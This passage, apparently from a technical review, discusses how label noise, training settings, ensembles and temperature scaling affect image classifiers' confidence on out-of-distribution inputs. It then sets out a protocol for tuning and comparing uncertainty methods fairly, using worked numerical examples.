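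When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, the best AUROC for confidence was 0.709 with the annotators' errors and 0.669 with evenly spread errors, compared with 0.799 for correct labels. On a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites, however, the best result for confidence was higher with evenly spread errors than with real ones.

Label errors that are spread evenly across classes make a network's estimates moderate even when training succeeds. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true class 60% and each of the others about 4.4%. A network that learns this perfectly classifies every image correctly, but its confidence never exceeds 60%. According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, evenly spread errors make it hard for a network to learn which images it should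 be less sure about, so its confidence is low on all familiar images. When errors are concentrated in certain classes or kinds of image, the network can remain confident about the rest.

Learning rate and weight decay also change a network's features without necessarily changing its accuracy much. In 2026, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four weight decays and two optimisers. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly. Chou and colleagues then froze the networks' features and trained a new final layer to classify CIFAR-100 images. They wanted to use measurements on CIFAR-10 alone to predict how well this would work.

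Their main measurements describe the clouds of points that the images of each class form in the last hidden layer. How easily a linear boundary can separate these clouds depends on

Ψ · (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius and Ψ is a third geometric factor, which they call effective utility. Halving D while the other two stay the same doubles the result. Training can therefore make the known classes easier to separate by flattening the clouds, but this may discard features that would help with other classes.

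The results fit this explanation. The correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was 0.68 to 0.95 for CIFAR-100, depending on the architecture, but only 0.12 to 0.76 for CIFAR-10.

Chou and colleagues then compared the older and newer sets of weights that the PyTorch library offers for 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, but choosing by that accuracy would have picked the better set for nine other image datasets in only 37% of cases, which is worse than chance. Choosing by the geometric measurements would have been right in 73% of cases.

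These results measure how useful the features are for learning new classes, not how well the network detects OOD images. A network can have excellent features for a new task and still be confident about images it never learned to classify. However, TorchVision 2 also comes from PyTorch's developers, and Krumpl and colleagues found that it compressed the features of familiar images and made OOD images harder to detect. Compression may cause both problems, but neither study tested this directly.

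### From correlation to cause

Correlations between accuracy and AUROC cannot show whether moderate estimates come from poor training, because AUROC measures how well the estimates separate familiar inputs from OOD ones, not how high the estimates are. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to compare each network's average confidence on OOD inputs with its loss on held-out familiar data.

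The correlation also depends on which networks are in the collection. Fifteen of the 56 ResNets belong to the adversarial series, and without the strongly altered ones the positive half of the pattern would be much weaker. Public collections contain few failures, since hardly anyone publishes a network trained with an unsuitable learning rate. The synthetic grid search included such networks, so its finding that moderate networks tend to be poorly trained could be correct for a grid of untested settings, even if accuracy and detection are almost unrelated among published networks.

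The TorchVision 2 network shows that high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration or good OOD detection. The network trained on altered textures detects OOD inputs fairly well despite its low accuracy. These two examples don't show how common such cases are, because the 56 recipes are not a random sample of the settings people use.

Evidence about causes has to come from changing one setting at a time. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in a single training choice and found that knowledge distillation, in which a network is trained to match another network's outputs, consistently improved detection.

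Such comparisons also need repeated runs. Abdelzad and colleagues trained five networks on images of clothing with the same optimiser, changing only the random starting weights. When they tested the networks' confidence on handwritten digits, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.74, with a standard deviation of about 0.037. With that much variation, it would take about 12 runs of each setting for a difference of 0.03 between two settings to be twice its standard error.

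## How uncertainty methods are tuned and compared, and how to do it fairly

How researchers choose each uncertainty method's settings can affect which method looks best. If they choose settings that give moderate estimates on out-of-distribution inputs, they may get a network that has learned nothing.

### Choosing among three networks

Suppose two classes overlap so much that nobody could classify more than 74% of inputs correctly. Three invented networks have these results:

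| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 0.99 |
| B | 66% | 0.70 |
| C | 50% | 0.50 |

Anyone who selects the network with the lowest OOD confidence will choose C, which is only guessing.

Selecting by AUROC, with confidence as the score, doesn't help, because it can rank C highest. If the networks are calibrated, their average confidence on familiar inputs equals their accuracy, so A averages 0.73 on familiar inputs, compared with 0.99 on OOD ones. If A gives every OOD input 0.99 and gives 5% of familiar inputs a higher confidence, its AUROC is 0.05. If B gives every OOD input 0.70 and gives 40% of familiar inputs a higher confidence, its AUROC is 0.40. C's AUROC is 0.50 because it gives every input the same confidence, 0.50.

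An accuracy floor of 65% excludes C and leaves A and B, of which B has the lower OOD confidence. A floor of 70% also excludes B, leaving only A. Because the floor can decide the winner, researchers should base it on what the task requires and set it before they see any OOD results.

A comparison at matched accuracy tests whether a method makes a network cautious other than by lowering its accuracy. Suppose a new training method produced B. The researchers train another network in the ordinary way, stop when it reaches 66% accuracy, and measure its OOD confidence. If this is 0.71, the new method achieved almost nothing beyond what stopping early would have. If it is 0.95, lower accuracy alone doesn't explain B's caution. The researchers need more than one such reference network, because a network may reach only 66% if it is too small, had too little data or stopped training too soon, and its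 OOD confidence may differ in each case.

### Ensembles and single networks of equal performance

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made a matched comparison of ensembles and single networks. They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, and built ensembles of four networks. For each model, they plotted performance on familiar test images against performance on shifted images, such as newly collected or blurred photographs of the same classes.

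When accuracy on shifted images was plotted against accuracy on familiar images, the single networks lay close to a straight line, and the ensembles lay on almost the same line. An ensemble did better on shifted images than its members, but no better than a single network equally good on familiar images. The same was true of the quality of the probabilities. For example, an ensemble of four 18-layer networks and one wider network both had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones.

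Abe and colleagues also checked whether disagreement between members adds information. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σp_k², where p_k is the probability of class k. For an ensemble,

U(average prediction) = average of the members' U + variance between members.

If two ensemble members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between them, added over both classes, is 0.08. The uncertainty of the average prediction is the sum of these two figures, 0.42. Variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but when Abe and colleagues compared shifted and familiar images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same. Most of the evidence that an image was shifted was therefore already in the members' own probabilities.

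This result covers only changed conditions, so ensembles might still be better at detecting objects from unknown classes. Later theory supports part of the explanation. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. It proves that when such networks have more than enough parameters to fit the data, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance between ensemble members then measures the expected effect of making the network larger, which is not what people usually mean by uncertainty.

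### Putting networks on the same scale

Two networks with equal accuracy may have logits of different sizes, which temperature scaling can change. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that temperature scaling can reverse a ranking of uncertainty methods, even on data similar to the training data.

In an invented two-class example, network P is right 80% of the time and always gives 99% confidence, while network Q is right 75% of the time and always gives 75%. P's average cross-entropy loss is 0.93 and Q's is 0.56, so Q looks better. Temperature scaling lowers P's confidence to 80% and its loss to 0.50. Q needs no correction, so its loss stays at 0.56 and P is now the better network.

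Ashukha and colleagues found that, for ensembles on ImageNet, averaging predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image made the loss worse without temperature scaling but better with it. They conclude that researchers should compare losses only at each model's best temperature. To find that temperature without a separate validation set, they fitted it on half of the test images, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits.

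After this step, the log-likelihood (the loss with its sign reversed) had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. A good log-likelihood therefore mostly shows that a network classifies well, and gives little evidence about how it handles OOD inputs.

Ashukha and colleagues also introduced a measure for comparing ensemble methods, the number of separately trained networks an ordinary ensemble would need to perform as well as a given method. Many popular methods that average dozens of predictions did no better than an ordinary ensemble of a few networks.

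Researchers can also apply temperature scaling before comparing OOD confidence, provided they fit each temperature only on familiar data. If a network had low confidence only because its logits were too small, scaling raises its confidence on both familiar and OOD inputs. Network C's confidence stays at 0.50 because its logits are equal, and dividing them by the same temperature keeps them equal.

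### The rule for choosing settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) measured how much the selection rule affects a comparison. In its tasks, a network learns from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then classifies images from one it has never seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, trying 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

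They then selected among the 20 combinations using three rules. The table compares the resulting accuracy of ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on coloured digits, where colour is correlated with the right label but the correlation changes between domains. IRM is designed to ignore such correlations.

| Data used to select the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
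| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only if researchers choose its settings using images from the test domain, which they would not normally have. IRM's average over all seven datasets ranked eighth of nine under the first rule and second under the third. Ordinary training stayed within one point of the best algorithm under every rule.

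Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings. They add that researchers should clearly label results that relied on the test domain.

Their study measured accuracy, but Lee and Kang (2026) applied the same idea to OOD detection in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. Researchers often use images from an OOD dataset to fit a detector, then test it on other images from the same dataset, which can't show whether the detector recognises unfamiliar images in general or only that dataset. Lee and Kang therefore also tested detectors on an OOD dataset they had left out of the fitting. The table gives average AUROC for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

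| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| 13 weights | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| One weight per feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with one weight per feature looks by far the best under the usual check, but on a new OOD dataset it does worse than the detector with no fitted parameters.

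For detectors that compute a weighted sum, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the lost separation:

L · (1 − cos θ).

Here L is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average features of familiar data and those of the OOD dataset. θ is the angle between the direction from familiar data to this OOD dataset and the average direction from familiar data to the other OOD datasets. If L is 2 and θ is 60°, the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1, and AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

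Lee and Kang found that a common practice, choosing a single constant on an OOD dataset reserved for that purpose, did not inflate AUROC on the other datasets.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of dataset reserved for tuning still changed the error rates of several detectors enough to alter their ranking. They propose using only familiar data, by leaving out some of the known classes, retraining the network on the rest, and tuning the detector to recognise the classes left out.

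Compared with tuning on the benchmark's reserved OOD dataset, this way of tuning had mixed results on CIFAR-10 with OOD images similar to the familiar ones. It raised the AUROC of ASH, a detector with one setting, from 0.753 to 0.780, but lowered the AUROC of PLF, which has seven settings, from 0.897 to 0.868. When Lee and Kang tried Mondal and colleagues' approach on CIFAR-100, the constant it selected varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they left out, and the tuned detector did worse than the one with nothing fitted.

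### A different best setting for every kind of image

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors with a total of 3,795 combinations of settings. In one experiment, networks learned to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, and photographs with ink marks served as OOD images. Most detectors worked better when the ink was similar in colour to the reddish lesions.

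The result depended on the detectors' settings. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance and can take features from any of 66 places in an 18-layer network. It detected red ink better than black or purple ink at most of these places, but not at all of them. Someone who tested only one place could have missed the effect, so the wide search helped to discover it.

For each kind of OOD image, Anthony and colleagues then reported the setting with the highest average AUROC on that kind. Suppose one setting gives 0.85 for red ink and 0.60 for black, and another gives 0.70 and 0.75. Choosing the best setting for each colour gives 0.85 for red and 0.75 for black, which no single setting achieves. The difference, red minus black, is then 0.10, although it is 0.25 at the first setting and −0.05 at the second.

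Scores selected in this way are upper limits. They support the claim that most detectors do worse on dissimilar colours, even with the best setting for each colour. They don't show how well a detector would work in a clinic, where the user has to choose one setting without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will appear. They also aren't a fair basis for ranking the detectors, because ordinary confidence had one setting and a nearest-neighbour detector had 330.

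Selection may also have favoured red ink because only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black. At an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06 with 22 OOD images and 0.01 with 839, so the best of many settings can exceed its true AUROC by more for red ink. Anthony and colleagues averaged over 25 networks, but this doesn't remove the error that comes from having so few photographs. However, they found the same effect with colour charts, using about 950 images in similar colours and 1,200 in dissimilar ones. They also found it for most detectors when they digitally changed the charts' colours.

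### How much searching each method gets

A method with more settings to try has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose all of a detector's settings are equally good, but their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest score among four settings will exceed the true AUROC by 0.02, and the highest among 330 will exceed it by 0.06. Neighbouring settings usually give similar scores, so the effect is smaller in practice.

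*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) searched much less widely for the established detector ReAct than for its own method, trying three settings against 80 on ImageNet. Choosing settings on validation images separate from the test images reduces the advantage a larger search gets from luck, but a finer search can still find a setting that is really better.

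Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, found that hyperparameter selection and the number of datasets contributed much more to unstable rankings than random seeds or the evaluation metric did. But choosing a convenient benchmark could not easily make a consistently weak algorithm look competitive.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) provides similar evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It reports that a hyperparameter search often finds strong settings well before it gives a stable ranking of algorithms. Hyperparameters caused more variation than random seeds, and extra seeds could not make up for too small a search. Researchers still need repeated runs, but these measure only the variation at the settings they tried.

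### A protocol for fair comparisons

Six rules would prevent most of these failures.

1. Fix the selection rule and any accuracy floor before looking at OOD results. This prevents researchers from selecting network C, or a detector that recognises only one OOD dataset. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) provides a working example. It selected network settings by accuracy on held-out familiar images, used a reserved OOD dataset only to choose between two detection scores, and kept the OOD test sets for the final results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds a useful safeguard, which is to make sure that the OOD images for tuning and testing have no classes in common.

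2. Tune every method equally, including the simplest one. Otherwise, a new method may win only because its inventors searched harder for good settings. Equal tuning means an equal number of trials over a suitable range, which need not be the same range for every method. Large networks, for example, usually need smaller learning rates. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the researchers should widen it.

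3. Publish every network in the search, including the failures, as a point on a chart of accuracy against OOD score. Readers could then count the exceptions to a tendency such as the one Grefsrud and colleagues report, apply their own accuracy floor and compare methods at matched accuracy. A second chart with held-out loss instead of accuracy would reveal networks that classify well but give poor probabilities.

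4. Report both level and separation, for each OOD dataset. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, so reporting only one can hide a failure. Researchers should give these figures before and after temperature scaling, so that readers can see how much of the difference is only a matter of scale.

5. Show the individual members of an ensemble. A moderate average can hide members that all give extreme estimates. For data with two features, a chart could follow each member's output along a line from the centre of the data outwards. Readers could then see whether the members learned the same pattern and diverged only beyond the data, or never agreed in the first place.

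6. Include a case in which the right answer is known. Nobody knows the correct class probabilities for a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the classes, so a moderate estimate there can't be checked directly. With synthetic data, researchers know the long-run class frequencies and where the training data run out. A task with two identical classes is a useful addition, because any estimate far from 0.5 is then an error. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared 21 methods for predicting numbers on tasks with known answers, and used neither those answers nor the evaluation points for tuning.

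### Objections to the protocol

Tuning every method equally takes a lot of computing. In that comparison of 21 methods, 6,552 separate searches took about 3,150 hours of computing, slightly more than the 2,850 hours for training the final models. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), a comparison on 22 datasets of drug properties, saved time by sharing one search for network settings among several uncertainty methods. Sharing is reasonable if all the methods start from the same kind of network, but it may favour a method that happens to suit the shared settings. Researchers without enough computing for a full search can still publish the networks they trained, which takes almost no extra work, and avoid claiming a precise ranking.

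A rule based only on familiar data may also discard useful information. Two networks can have the same held-out loss but behave very differently on OOD inputs, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the more cautious one. Researchers can use a reserved OOD dataset to choose between such networks, as long as they test the chosen one on other OOD datasets. If users know what kind of OOD input to expect, such as medical photographs with ink marks, it makes sense to tune on examples of it. The resulting score measures how well the detector finds ink rather than unfamiliar images in general.

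Synthetic tasks have limits too, because a method that fails on data with two features may work on photographs. The failure is still worth reporting, because it shows that the method doesn't always produce uncertain predictions where training data are missing.

The strongest objection to an accuracy floor is that some users would give up accuracy for caution, and the floor could exclude the network they need. Grefsrud and colleagues acknowledge that where data are scarce, a bias towards 0.5 is desirable because it reduces confident errors.

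Suppose acting on a prediction for an OOD input does 50 times as much harm as a mistake on a familiar input, and network B makes 70 more mistakes than network A per 1,000 familiar inputs. If users act on all of A's predictions for OOD inputs and none of B's, using B causes less harm overall when there are at least two OOD inputs for every 1,000 familiar ones.

But this assumes that B's estimates stop users from acting on OOD inputs but not on familiar ones. B's average confidence is 0.70 on OOD inputs and 0.66 on familiar ones, so a confidence threshold that rejected the OOD inputs would reject most familiar inputs too. B would need another score to separate the two groups, such as disagreement between ensemble members. Alternatively, combining A with a separate detector might provide the same caution without the 70 extra mistakes.
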